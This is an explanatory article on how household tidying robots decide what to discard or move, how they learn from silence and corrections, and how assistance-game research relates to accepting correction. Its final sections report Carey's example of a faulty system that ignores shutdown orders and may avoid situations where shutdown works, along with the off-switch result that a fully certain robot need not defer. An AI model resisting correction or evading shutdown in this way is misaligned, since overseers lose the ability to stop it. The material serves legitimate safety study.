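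These nine people had a disorder that makes such losses unusually painful, and most had lost many things at once, so a household whose robot bins one receipt will not react like this. But Parker and colleagues cite an estimate that 2.5% of people have the disorder, so a company with a thousand typical customers could expect about 25 to have it. The person who books the robot might also be a relative who wants the home cleared, and a relative's instruction wouldn't show that the owner consents.

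### A decision about the drawing

Suppose the robot is 97% sure that the drawing is rubbish. Asking about it carries a penalty of 1, in the same units as before, and throwing it away wrongly carries a penalty of 200. The robot can also put it in a holding box, where objects it is unsure about stay until someone in the household has looked through them. If the drawing is rubbish, using the box carries a penalty of 0.5, because the drawing takes up space and needs a later trip to the bin. If somebody wanted it, the penalty is 2, because they have to go and get it.

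| Action | Drawing is rubbish | Somebody wanted it | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw it away | 0 | 200 | 0.03 × 200 = 6 |
| Ask | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Put it in the holding box | 0.5 | 2 | 0.97 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 2 ≈ 0.55 |

The box has the lowest expected cost, and throwing the drawing away costs about eleven times as much. To see how sure the robot would have to be before it used the bin, let p be the probability that the drawing is rubbish. The bin beats the box when

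200 × (1 − p) < 0.5 × p + 2 × (1 − p), which means p > 198/198.5, or about 99.7%.

Using the box is better than asking when p is above two thirds. So the robot should ask below that, use the box up to 99.7%, and use the bin only above 99.7%.

Even at 97% confidence, a robot's mistakes add up over repeated decisions. If it throws away ten objects a week and 97% of them are unwanted, it will discard about 16 wanted things in a year. At 99.7%, it will discard one or two.

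The answer depends heavily on the penalty of 200. If the object were an empty juice bottle that someone might have wanted to refill, the penalty for a mistake might be 2. The expected penalty for binning it at 97% confidence would then be 0.06, and the robot should go ahead. But the robot can't tell that this particular drawing is worth 200. A designer would have to assign the high penalty to whole kinds of object, such as any paper that someone has drawn or written on, and accept that the box will collect a lot of old shopping lists.

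### If nobody checks the box

The box costs only 2 for a wanted drawing if somebody finds the drawing there. Suppose the robot empties the box every month and nobody ever looks inside. The drawing then ends up in the bin a few weeks late, and the expected cost of using the box is

0.97 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 200 ≈ 6.5.

This is slightly worse than using the bin straight away, because the robot has handled everything twice, and asking becomes the best choice.

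Most households would probably check sometimes. If c is the chance that someone rescues a wanted object before the robot empties the box, the expected cost is

0.97 × 0.5 + 0.03 × (2 × c + 200 × (1 − c)) ≈ 6.5 − 5.9 × c.

This is less than 1, the penalty for asking, only if c is above about 92%. So a household that rescues nine out of ten wanted objects from the box would still do better if the robot asked about the drawing.

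A box that the robot never empties is much safer. The drawing survives, and at worst its owner spends a while looking for it. If the penalty for that search is 10 instead of 2, the expected penalty for using the box rises to about 0.8, which is still lower than the penalty for asking. The robot should therefore keep the contents until somebody agrees to throw them away, however long that takes.

To stop the box from overflowing, the robot could lay out the contents and send the household one photograph of them. If looking over 20 objects counts as a burden of 5, that adds 0.25 per object, and the total is again about 0.8. A photograph would also help people who can't remember what they had. Neither the box nor the photograph works for half-eaten food or sour milk, which have to be thrown out immediately.

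### Two robots that throw things away

In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model, GPT Astra, controlled a Unitree G1 humanoid as it explored a kitchen that was new to it. In one demonstration, the robot was told to gather the coffee bags and throw away the milk and orange juice cartons "that have gone bad". In another, it fetched a person's medicine from a drawer and then threw out "the bad carton", as the person had asked.

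In both cases a person had already decided what kind of thing should go, and the robot had to find it and put it in a bin. Doing that in an unfamiliar kitchen is impressive. Telling which cartons have gone bad takes some judgement, since cameras and a laser scanner can't detect smells, but a mistake would waste only a carton of milk. The demonstrations give little evidence about whether the robot would have thrown away a drawing.

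The robot in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* had no instruction from a user when it cleared a desk. The system, called Thea, worked as follows:

1. A monitoring program waited until nobody was at the desk and there were still objects on it.
2. A vision-language model loaded a page of written rules about what to remove from a desk and what to keep.
3. It classed an empty juice bottle as rubbish and everything else, including whatever it was unsure about, as things to leave alone.
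4. The robot sent the user a message that it was about to discard the bottle, and carried on without waiting for a reply.
5. It dropped the bottle in the bin, and a separate model checked the camera images to confirm that the grippers were empty and no bottle was visible outside the bin.
6. The robot sent a second message to report that it had finished.

Leaving uncertain items alone is the right default, and binning an empty bottle without permission is reasonable by the arithmetic above. The advance message gives limited protection because the robot starts only when the user is away from the desk, and the user must read the message and object before the robot reaches the bin. That wouldn't be enough protection for a drawing. Thea also has a command for asking the user a question and waiting for the answer, which a designer could require before the robot throws away anything except ordinary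 packaging.

Such a requirement would need firm enforcement, but the rules for tidying the desk are only advice that the model takes into account. Thea has safety checks that the model can't skip, but the main one stops the robot from driving into things. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* argues that safety measures must come before an action because many physical actions can't be undone, and dropping something in a bin is a clear example. A designer could add a check that blocks the disposal command unless the object is on an approved list or a person has agreed.

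### How often robots throw away the wrong thing

A robot that correctly discards one bottle could still have almost any error rate. The 99.7% threshold for the drawing corresponds to about one mistake in 400. To be 95% confident that the robot's true error rate is lower than that, a tester would need to see about 1,200 disposals in a row without a mistake. A robot that made one mistake in 400 would have a 5% chance of such a run.

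In the repeated tests of Thea, robots put objects in a basket or delivered them to a table rather than throw them away. The model that checks the robot's work was right 93.3% of the time about whether an action had succeeded, failed or was still under way. It would count putting a drawing in the bin as a success even if the person wanted to keep the drawing.

Some benchmarks include rubbish, but they mainly reward getting it into the bin. In *E0.5* (2026), the score for trash disposal is the share of designated objects that the robot puts in the bin. Every object set out for the test is meant to be thrown away, so a robot that threw away everything it saw would get full marks. The objects in the training demonstrations include crumpled paper.

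In *CIRRA*, Zhang, Nan and colleagues (2026) test how a robot should react when it receives a new instruction while busy. Twenty of their 120 written episodes concern waste. In half of those, the robot should ask a question because the instruction leaves the action or the place unclear, not because someone might want to keep the object. Their own system chose the right reaction in 95% of the waste episodes, compared with 0% to 75% for rival methods.

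RobotAgentBench comes closest to the problem a household faces, because it mixes rubbish with belongings. In one task, Mao and colleagues tell the robot to clear a table without discarding reusable belongings. But these are items such as wallets and glasses cases, which are easy to tell from rubbish. The robot also earns partial credit as soon as it touches an object, so in an open-ended tidying run, a robot that dropped a wallet in the bin could score higher than one that never reached the wallet. The results don't include a separate count of belongings thrown away.

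Neither the demonstrations nor these benchmarks measure how often a robot throws away something a person wanted, so there is little direct evidence. A holding box could help provide it. For a trial period, the robot could put everything it would have binned into the box, and the residents would take out whatever they wanted to keep. Each object they took out would count as a mistake, with a penalty of 2 instead of 200. A hundred homes that each put ten objects a week in a box would produce 1,200 keep-or-discard decisions in less than two weeks.

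## Tidying without being asked and learning from corrections

In most tests so far, somebody had given the robot a task, such as putting away groceries or clearing a desk. A robot that lives with a family also has to decide when something needs doing. The family still has to do the planning if the robot waits for instructions, but if it acts on its own, people will sometimes have to undo what it did.

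### Three levels of initiative

In their September 2026 paper, Patel and Chernova sort robots by what they know when they act:

| Level | Does the robot know the goal? | Does it know how the person will act? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive assistance | Yes | Yes, or the person is away | Someone tells it to shelve the shopping while the house is empty |
| Collaborative assistance | Yes | No | It clears the table alongside someone after dinner |
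| Unprompted assistance | No | No | It sets out a bowl because this person usually eats at eight |

Only unprompted assistance spares people the effort of delegating, so Patel and Chernova concentrate on it. They measure a robot's worth by comparing a day with the robot to the same day without it:

worth = (value with robot − value without) − (cost with robot − cost without).

Value is the total worth of everything that gets done, and cost is mainly the person's effort. A robot can add value by watering a plant that everyone would have forgotten, or by freeing time for something better. It can also reduce the effort of things the person would have done anyway. In the experiments the person's goals barely change, so the comparison is a count of the objects the person has to move.

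Suppose that without a robot, someone would move ten objects before leaving for work. The robot puts the bowl, the cereal and the spoon on the table in advance, which saves three moves. It also carries the laptop from the desk to the sofa, and the person carries it back. With the other seven moves, the person makes eight instead of ten, so the net saving is (3 − 1) / 10 = 20%.

If the person had been planning to move the laptop anyway, they would now move it from the sofa instead of the desk, which Patel and Chernova call a perturbed action. The person makes seven moves instead of ten, or 30% fewer, but has to find the laptop first. The paper reports perturbed actions separately because the extra effort depends on the person and the task. If finding the laptop took as much effort as three ordinary moves, the robot would have saved the person no effort overall.

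Earlier studies used an F1 score, which combines two rates. On the morning with the reversal, three of the robot's four moves were helpful (0.75), and it took over three of the person's ten moves (0.30), so the F1 score is 2 × 0.75 × 0.30 / (0.75 + 0.30) ≈ 0.43.

### Learning a household's routine

A robot needs weeks of data to learn when people move things. *Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling* (Patel and Chernova, 2022) describes HOMER, the dataset that COIN's test drew on. The researchers asked 21 online workers what time of day they do everyday activities, and had 23 other participants write out the steps of each activity. They combined the answers to generate more than 50 days of object movements for each of five simulated households. *Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance* (Patel, Prakash and Chernova, 2023) adapts HOMER into HOMER+,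 which has three households and more variety within each one, such as cereal on some days and oatmeal on others.

The 2023 paper also introduces SLaTe-PRO. Every ten minutes, this program compresses what has just moved and, if available, a label for the person's activity into a list of 16 numbers. It uses the day's history and the time to predict how the list will change, then translates the prediction back into object positions. The history lets it learn that someone who has had breakfast is unlikely to have it again that day. It scored 0.57 on HOMER+, or 0.60 when it could ask questions, compared with 0.43 for an earlier system. It did best on regular habits, reaching 0.97 for a tube of toothpaste that one simulated person used at almost the same time every day.

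Bartoli, Doğan and Leite (2024), in *STREAK*, tackle a different problem. A network that learns one household's routine and then another's tends to forget the first. STREAK therefore adds a penalty to its training:

penalty = (λ / 2) × Σ Fᵢ × (new valueᵢ − old valueᵢ)².

The sum covers all the numbers inside the network, and Fᵢ is large for those that mattered most to its earlier predictions. STREAK also stores typical examples from past households and trains on them again.

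### Why recordings overstate success

The researchers first tested both programs offline, on fixed records of behaviour. At each step, the software compared the robot's predicted moves with the person's next moves, then went on to the next recorded moment without carrying out the robot's moves. For example, if the robot would have moved the laptop from the desk to the sofa, the laptop was still on the desk in the next step.

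Patel and Chernova instead ran a closed-loop evaluation, in which the robot's moves change the simulated home and the person responds to them. They used two kinds of simulated user. Both follow HOMER+ routines and skip any move the robot has already made. The scripted user never reacts to the robot and fetches things from wherever they are. The reacting user is a language model, GPT-4o mini, which is given the day's events so far and the person's plans for the next two hours. It can leave an object where the robot put it, move it back, or carry it straight to where the person will need it.

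| Robot | F1, recordings | F1, reacting user | Net moves saved, reacting user | Moves perturbed, reacting user | Net moves saved, scripted user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.216 | 2.1% | 18.1% | 16.6% |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.002 | −159.9% | 10.6% | 20.3% |
| Language model alone | not reported | 0.076 | −174.5% | 62.1% | 19.5% |
| GAP | not reported | 0.388 | 17.7% | 11.7% | 30.8% |
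| Upper bound | not reported | 0.617 | 44.4% | 8.2% | 51.3% |

A person who would have made 100 moves alone made about 260 with STREAK, mostly to put things back. Patel and Chernova had already limited STREAK to two moves per ten-minute step to keep it from running out of control. SLaTe-PRO's average saving was 2.1%, but results varied so much that it must have added work in at least one of the three households. The scripted user's figures look better partly because that user never puts anything back, so the net saving can't fall below zero. STREAK's harm shows up instead in the 48.3% of the scripted user's moves that it perturbed.

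The upper-bound robot has perfect information about what the person will do and acts one step ahead. It still saves less than half of the reacting user's moves, because it can't keep up when several come in quick succession. Patel and Chernova's system, GAP, saves about 40% as many moves as the upper-bound robot.

They give two reasons why recordings mislead. One is that mistakes accumulate. A misplaced laptop, for example, creates a situation the robot has never seen, which makes another mistake more likely. Suppose a robot initially makes a mistake in 10% of its ten-minute steps, and each mistake raises that rate by one percentage point. After 90 mistakes, it will go wrong at every step. By Patel and Chernova's formula, there is a 95% chance that this happens within about 1,350 steps, or less than two weeks of 18-hour days. This calculation makes the harsh assumption that neither retraining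 nor a person's corrections ever help the robot recover.

The other reason is that people change their plans when they get help. In the paper's example, a busy person always makes scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns. If the robot takes over the toast and hash browns, the person may have time to make an omelette with vegetables, but a robot trained on the old breakfast won't have learned to fetch the vegetables. Recordings can therefore also miss ways a robot could help. The simulation doesn't test this, because its users keep to the goals in HOMER+.

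### How GAP works

GAP stands for grounding, anticipation and planning. It predicts what the person is trying to do as well as which object will move next:

1. A language model reads each day's log of object movements, divides it into activities and names them, for example "cereal_or_oatmeal_breakfast". It can merge or rename activities later and leave out stray moves.
2. For each activity, the software builds a graph of the person's usual moves, with how often one follows another and when each one happens.
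3. During the day, the robot keeps 1,000 guesses about which activities are under way and how far along they are. Each move by the person makes some guesses more likely and others less.
4. A small neural network predicts the next activity and when it will start.
5. A planner lists moves that would help with the current or next activity. It favours a move if the steps before it are complete, the person would make it soon, and the person has accepted that object in that place before.

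This structure helps GAP work when people adapt to what the robot has done. If someone eats at the counter because the robot left the bowl there, the activity is still breakfast, and the robot can still bring the milk.

Suppose the robot puts the bowl on the table and the person returns it to the cupboard. GAP learns from this in several ways. It avoids repeating the move for a while that day, and it lowers its estimate of how often the person accepts the bowl on the table. It also doubts the guesses in which its own move had counted as a step of breakfast, multiplying their weight by

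0.001 / (0.001 + p),

where p is the probability of that move in the activity's graph. If p is 0.5, those guesses keep only about 0.2% of their weight.

GAP also adjusts how early it acts. At first, it makes moves up to 30 minutes before the person would. Each success lengthens the limit for that move by 1⅔ minutes, and each reversal shortens it by 3⅓ minutes. These changes cancel out when people reverse one move in three, the rate Patel and Chernova chose as a target. Many households would probably find that rate too high. With a target of one in ten, a success would add half a minute and a reversal would subtract four and a half.

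With the reacting user, 62% of GAP's moves for current activities and 53% of its moves for future activities were helpful. If undoing a bad move takes as much effort as a good move saves, the robot saves effort overall only when more than half of its moves are helpful. Its preparations for future activities would therefore save only a little effort overall.

### Training on a home the robot has rearranged

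Once a robot starts moving things, its own choices become part of the data it learns from. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, use the term auto-induced distributional shift for an algorithm that changes the distribution of its own inputs. Recommendation software has the same problem because its recommendations affect what people do, and it then trains on what they did (*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, 2022).

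A home robot might put the mugs on the left shelf by mistake. If nobody minds enough to move them, the data it next trains on will include several mugs on the left. People may eventually start returning mugs there because that is where the others are. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a self-fulfilling feedback loop, in which the model's decisions bring about what it predicted. The loop also weakens Shah and colleagues' method of inferring what people want from the state of their home, because the robot has created part of that state.

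Every five days, Patel and Chernova retrained each robot on all past data, including its own moves. To see how much this mattered, they also ran a version with the scripted user where the robot only watched until the last five days. In that version, SLaTe-PRO saved 24.2% of moves instead of 16.6%, and GAP saved 36.1% instead of 30.8%. But GAP also perturbed more moves, 16.0% instead of 10.1%, probably because it had less practice learning from people's reactions. STREAK did much worse, saving 0.4% instead of 20.3%.

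Leaving the robot's rejected moves out of the training data made the results worse. When Patel and Chernova tried this with the scripted user, net savings fell by 14.3 percentage points and perturbed moves rose by 19.1 points. They suggest that without the mistakes, the training data look even less like the home where the robot has to work. The laptop will sometimes be on the sofa because the robot put it there, and the robot needs examples of what the person does then. They didn't test this explanation separately, but if it is right, a designer should probably keep rejected moves in the data and label them as rejected.

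### Limits of the simulated user

These results show that a robot can do well on recordings and still make more work for someone who reacts to it. They are much weaker evidence of how much work GAP would save a real person, because the user was played by a small language model from 2024, and nobody has checked its reactions against those of people living with a robot. The same model served as the "language model alone" robot, so that robot's terrible score is weak evidence of how models available in late 2026 would do. Each simulated home also has only one resident, whose routine doesn't change over the weeks.

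Every action also has the same basic weight, so returning a private letter to its drawer counts as one move, just as putting a spoon back does. In one example in the simulated user's prompt, the robot puts raw steak in a kitchen cabinet and the user puts it back in the fridge. The robot loses one move's worth of credit, although in a real home the mistake could have made someone ill.

The prompt also tells the user "You just noticed" that the robot moved something. Real people often don't notice, which makes a lack of objection hard to interpret.

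### What silence means

When the robot puts a mug on the left shelf and the person doesn't react, they may be happy with it, may not think it worth correcting, or may not have seen it. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, studied how people use silence when they train a virtual dog to chase rats from a cornfield. Of the 227 trainers they classified, 125 usually rewarded correct moves and said nothing about wrong ones, so for most trainers silence was not a sign of approval. Only six did the reverse, while 93 usually responded to both and three seldom responded at all.

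People living with a tidying robot aren't there to train it, and few would praise it for every mug. They may be more likely to speak up only about mistakes. But the robot still has to learn what each person's silence means. Suppose it was 80% sure of the mug's place before it acted. The table uses Bayes' rule to show how sure it should be after nobody responds:

| The person | Chance of silence if the place is right | Chance of silence if it is wrong | Chance the place is right after silence |
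|---|---|---|---|
| Usually praises good moves and ignores bad ones | 0.10 | 0.90 | 31% |
| Corrects 90% of mistakes and notices every move | 1.00 | 0.10 | 98% |
| Corrects 90% of the mistakes they notice, but notices only half | 1.00 | 0.55 | 88% |
| Never responds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 80% |

Loftin and colleagues' program estimates a trainer's habits from cases where it already has the right answer. It learned the whole task correctly in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a version built on the assumption that people usually respond to both right and wrong moves.

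People are more likely to tolerate a robot's mistake when correcting it takes more effort. *MILE* (2025) models a person's decision to intervene as depending partly on the effort required and on what they expect the robot to do. Someone might move a misplaced mug back but leave a heavy box in the wrong corner for months. A robot that took an uncorrected box as approval just as readily as an uncorrected mug would be too confident that the box was in the right place.

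People can miss changes that happen in front of them. In an experiment described in *The hazards of perception*, a researcher stopped pedestrians to talk, and another person took the researcher's place while workmen carried a door between them. Only half the pedestrians noticed. People also overestimate how much they see. *A Comparison of Change Blindness in Real-World and On-Screen Viewing* notes that they usually react with disbelief when told of a change they missed. These experiments involve brief interruptions, and a household will discover a missing mug when someone wants it. But a vase moved along a shelf while everyone was at work could go unnoticed indefinitely.

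A robot can learn more from a lack of complaints if it sends people a short list of what it moved and where. It can also wait to see how people use those objects. If someone takes a mug from the shelf where the robot put it, uses it and returns it there, that is better evidence of approval than an afternoon without complaints, though the person may only be copying the robot.

### What a correction teaches

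A correction is clearer than silence but can still mislead the robot. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot and took over the controls when it seemed to be failing. Only 51.8% to 69.9% of their corrective actions were better than what the robot would have done. Those actions corrected the robot's movements, whereas people know much better where their own mugs go. Even so, someone in a hurry may put a mug down anywhere.

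*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) proposes that a robot can learn from when a person intervenes, as well as how. Someone who stops the robot as it reaches for a mug may not want the mug touched, while someone who waits until it opens the cupboard probably objects to putting the mug there. A robot that recorded only where the mug ended up would learn the same thing from both corrections.

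How a correction reaches the robot also affects what the robot learns. In *Pack It My Way*, Kotapati, Gao and Lin (2026) had 12 people correct a robot arm that was packing objects into a container, and compared two ways of relaying the corrections. In one, the person talked to a remote expert with over 200 hours of practice, who steered the arm. In the other, the person gave a single spoken instruction to a voice agent, which matched keywords to a fixed set of commands and used no large language model.

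The participants had three packing tasks: protecting a fragile object from a heavy one, packing objects tightly or loosely, and grouping related objects. In each, the robot first placed an object without knowing what the participant wanted, and the participant corrected it. The researchers then rearranged the other objects, and the robot had to apply the correction to the new layout.

People used fewer words with the voice agent than with the expert, and the difference was significant for protection and grouping. The corrected placements were about equally good with either for tight or loose packing and for grouping, but the study couldn't establish this for protection. After the rearrangement, grouping got significantly worse with the voice agent but not with the expert.

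Kotapati and colleagues think the voice agent lost the meaning of the instruction. It turned "group it with Object 2" into a distance and direction from Object 2. The grouping score compares distances to the related and unrelated objects:

score = 1 − distance to related / (distance to related + distance to unrelated).

Suppose the robot puts the object 5 cm to the right of its partner and 15 cm from the unrelated object. The score is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. If the rearrangement leaves the unrelated object 5 cm away on the other side, placing the object "5 cm to the right" scores only 1 − 5/10 = 0.5. A tidying robot that recorded "put the mug with the others" as "left shelf" would make the same mistake once the family moved the mugs.

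Eight of the 12 people found both channels equally easy. Five thought the expert was more reliable, three thought the voice agent was, and four saw no difference. The objects were all the same shape and carried printed markers, and each preference received only one correction, so the study can't show how well either channel would work over months in a home. A modern language model might also keep the meaning that the keywords lost.

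People also need to see that a correction has worked. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) points out that people may expect a robot not to repeat a mistake they have corrected. If the robot updates only in batches, they may not be able to tell which correction it learned from. GAP retrains every five days, but it partly avoids this problem by responding to reversals the same day.

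### When preferences change

A correction may mean that the robot was wrong, that today is an exception, or that the person has changed their mind. A change of mind is easiest to handle when the person announces it. In *CarryOn* (2026), a robot arm made sandwiches from toast, lettuce and ham. A user stated a preference in one conversation and revised it in a later one, then simply asked for a sandwich. The robot followed the revised preference in 20 of 24 subtasks.

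Few people would think to tell a robot that they now keep the mugs somewhere else. The HOMER and HOMER+ datasets don't include changes in a person's routine, and STREAK was designed for changes that come from moving between households. Li and colleagues note that tracking people's belongings at home over long periods is invasive and hard to do at scale, which helps explain the lack of data on changes within one home.

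GAP adapts to changing preferences by giving recent days more weight, and at each retraining it picks the weighting that best predicts the newest data. Suppose each day counts 0.85 times as much as the day after it, and a person keeps the mugs on the left shelf for 30 days and then on the right shelf for five. With equal weights, the right shelf would have 5/35 ≈ 14% of the evidence. With this weighting, it has about 56%, so the robot switches after five days.

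But the same weighting would make the robot abandon an old habit after relatives visit for a week, because their placements would make up about 68% of the evidence. The robot can't tell from placements alone whether the mugs have moved for good, so it is worth interrupting once to ask, "The mugs have been on the right this week. Should I keep putting them there?"

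## What tidying can and cannot show about learning human values

When a robot asks whether the mugs have moved for good, it assumes the person knows something it doesn't. AI safety researchers have built a mathematical model on that assumption, which they call an assistance game. They use it to study why AI systems, including ones far more capable than a tidying robot, would let people correct them, and when they would stop letting them.

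### A goal that only one player knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model of the same name. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goal from their behaviour, and the paper describes two flaws in using it alone. First, a robot that adopted the goals it inferred might try to get coffee for itself instead of for the person. Second, the method assumes that people act efficiently, and someone making coffee as fast as possible won't stop to show the robot where the spare coffee is.

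In an assistance game, the person and the robot receive the same reward, which depends on a goal θ. The person knows θ, while the robot knows only how likely each possible θ is. Each sees what the other does. The robot is rewarded only for giving the person what they want, so both benefit when it learns θ, and the person has a reason to teach it.

In a two-object version invented for illustration, a mug and a drawing are on the coffee table. Mary has one of two equally likely goals: "clear", where both objects should go, or "keep", where the mug should go and the drawing should stay. She takes one object with her as she leaves the room, and the robot decides what to do with the other. Each object that ends up where Mary wants it adds 1 to the score. The mug is on her way, but fetching the drawing subtracts 0.2.

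| How they play | "Clear" | "Keep" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot removes both objects before Mary can move | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Mary always takes the mug, and the robot removes the drawing | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Mary takes the drawing under "clear" and the mug under "keep". The robot removes a leftover mug but leaves a leftover drawing. | 1.8 | 2 | 1.9 |

Mary's two other strategies average at most 1.4 and 1.3, so the last row is the solution. The robot gains 0.4 by waiting and watching, but only because Mary's choice depends on her goal. If she always takes the mug because it is nearest, the robot learns nothing from watching her. A robot that wrongly assumed she was teaching would in that case average 1.5, no better than one that hadn't watched.

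Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same incentive to teach in an example about office supplies. Suppose a person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Working alone, they would make two staples. But a robot that saw this would make 90 staples, worth 45.9, when it could have made 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore does better to make one of each, which lowers the value of their own output by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's by 4.1.

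Larger games are much harder to solve. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the calculation exponentially smaller and dropped the requirement that the person be rational. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help build houses in the game Minecraft, where it faced more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A simulated player finished more of the house with the assistant, using 158 building moves, than it did alone using 200. When a person removed one block from a wall that was too tall, the assistant lowered the rest of the wall. But *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still describes full planning as too slow for a robot to do while it works. Its exact solution covers only problems where a single step can settle the robot's uncertainty.

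### Why an uncertain robot accepts correction

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces correction to one decision, in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot is about to clear away the drawing. It thinks there is a 90% chance that this is worth 1 to Mary and a 10% chance that it costs her 5. If Mary always makes the right decision, its options are worth:

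| The robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Announce the plan and wait | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 |

Waiting gains 0.5, the expected loss that Mary prevents. If the person never errs and the robot thinks its plan could be either good or bad, the robot always gains something by waiting. The gain arises because Mary's decision depends on what is good for her. If a random power cut might stop the robot instead, waiting for it would be worth less than acting.

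Mary might also make mistakes. If she decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 − e) − 0.5 × e, which is better than acting when e is below about 36%. A robot that is 99% sure of its plan should wait only if e is below about 5%. A robot that is completely sure should not wait for anyone who might be wrong.

Sometimes that is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a car driving a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. A designer also can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be of little use. The game has no penalty for waiting, but in a home waiting interrupts someone. When the robot is 99% sure, waiting for Mary adds only 0.05 even if she never makes a mistake, which may not be worth the interruption.

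### A robot that never considered the drawing

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) states two premises behind such games: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, and it starts out unsure what they are. The main objection is that even a robot that is unsure of the true goal can be considering a list of possible goals that leaves it out.

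Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a faulty reward function can defeat correction. An AI system chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. One system in ten has a sign error and counts the −50 as +54. A faulty system takes the risky action whatever the human orders, and ignores shutdown orders because it is certain that continuing is better. The −50 outcome occurs in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the 2 that the human can gain at best. A sign error is a different fault from a missing goal, but Carey says that wrong starting probabilities can cause the same problem.

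A robot may fail to learn from a correction if the person's actual goal is missing from its list. Suppose the list contains only two goals for used paper, recycling it and saving it to write on, and both mean taking the drawing off the side table. Mary says "stop", and the robot allows a 2% chance that someone says this by mistake. "Stop" would be a mistake under either goal, so it is equally unlikely under both, and Bayes' rule leaves the robot's beliefs unchanged. The robot might obey this time, but it would be just as ready to clear away the next drawing.

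Now add a third goal, that somebody wants to keep the drawing where it is, with a starting probability of 1%. If a person with this goal says "stop" 98% of the time, hearing it once raises the probability to

0.01 × 0.98 / (0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 33%.

A second, independent "stop" raises the probability to about 96%. If the starting probability is zero, it stays at zero however often Mary objects. Starting at 1% rather than zero also matters before she speaks. With the earlier penalty of 200 for wrongly discarding a drawing, a 1% chance carries an expected penalty of 2, which keeps the robot from using the bin if clearing the paper is worth only 1.

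APRICOT has the same weakness, since it assumes that its five candidates include a suitable preference. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) describes a similar failure in a simulated kitchen, where a robot used Turner and colleagues' penalty on side effects with its own candidate goals. The robot didn't save the flour needed for pasta when none of those goals gave it a reason to make pasta, but it did save the flour when it had a broader set of goals.

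A language model available in late 2026 would probably mention sentimental value if someone asked why a family might keep a drawing. If a tidying robot fails to consider that value, the cause is more likely to be the software around the model, which might only let the model choose a bin.

### Noticing that a goal is missing

One response is to give the robot more possible goals than it needs. In simulations for *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) found that a robot obeyed less often than it should when its model left out things the person cared about. It obeyed more often when its model included irrelevant things. They also had a robot obey its first ten orders while it checked whether the orders fit its model, and keep obeying if they didn't. This helped when the model was missing something and did no harm otherwise.

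Carey objects that the check fails if the robot can't tell two actions apart. For example, Mary might put every drawing in a folder while the robot's log records only "paper cleared". The robot would predict "paper cleared" correctly every time and pass the check, but then put the next drawing in the bin.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that estimates how well any of its possible goals explains a person's correction. If none explains it well, the robot changes its beliefs very little. Twelve people tested this check by pushing a robot arm as it carried a cup. When they corrected something outside the arm's model, such as the cup's angle in one task, the check brought the arm's behaviour closer to the target and reduced unwanted changes. When the model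 included what they were correcting, the check made no reliable difference.

But a wrong goal can also explain a correction well. In a related test, people moved the cup away from their bodies, a goal the robot's model didn't include. Some of their routes also avoided a laptop, and from those the robot confidently inferred that the laptop mattered. Similarly, if Mary takes a drawing out of the recycling and puts it back on the side table, the robot might learn that paper belongs on side tables. Bobu and colleagues warn that this kind of mistake gets more likely as the set of goals grows. Adding goals, as Milli and colleagues advise, may therefore make it harder to notice the ones still missing, unless the robot also sees more varied behaviour.

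The robot can also ask what it has missed. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot looks for features that vary widely between a person's demonstrations. If someone carries a cup past a laptop at very different distances, they may not care about the distance or may not have been paying attention to it, so the robot asks. But it can ask only about features already on its list.

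*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that can add to the list of features a robot considers. When someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model adds the laptop as something to avoid, extends the rule to other electronics, and stops considering an irrelevant bowl. Twelve people rated FLEX better at understanding their intent than two alternatives, one that could only add features and one that could only remove them. If Mary said "Tom made that", a similar robot might start to consider who made an object. But FLEX relies on a language model's common sense, which breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences, according to the paper. The robot also needs someone to object, and nobody may be watching when it picks up the first drawing.

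### Keeping the stop command separate

Carey therefore wants a stop command that works even when the robot's beliefs are wrong. In the example with the sign error, a built-in shutdown lets the human order the safe action and stop any system that doesn't comply. The expected result is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. However, a faulty system that has information about the shutdown may avoid situations where the shutdown works. Carey proposes a small, verified module that can override the rest of the system, and a design that gives the system no reason to remove the module.

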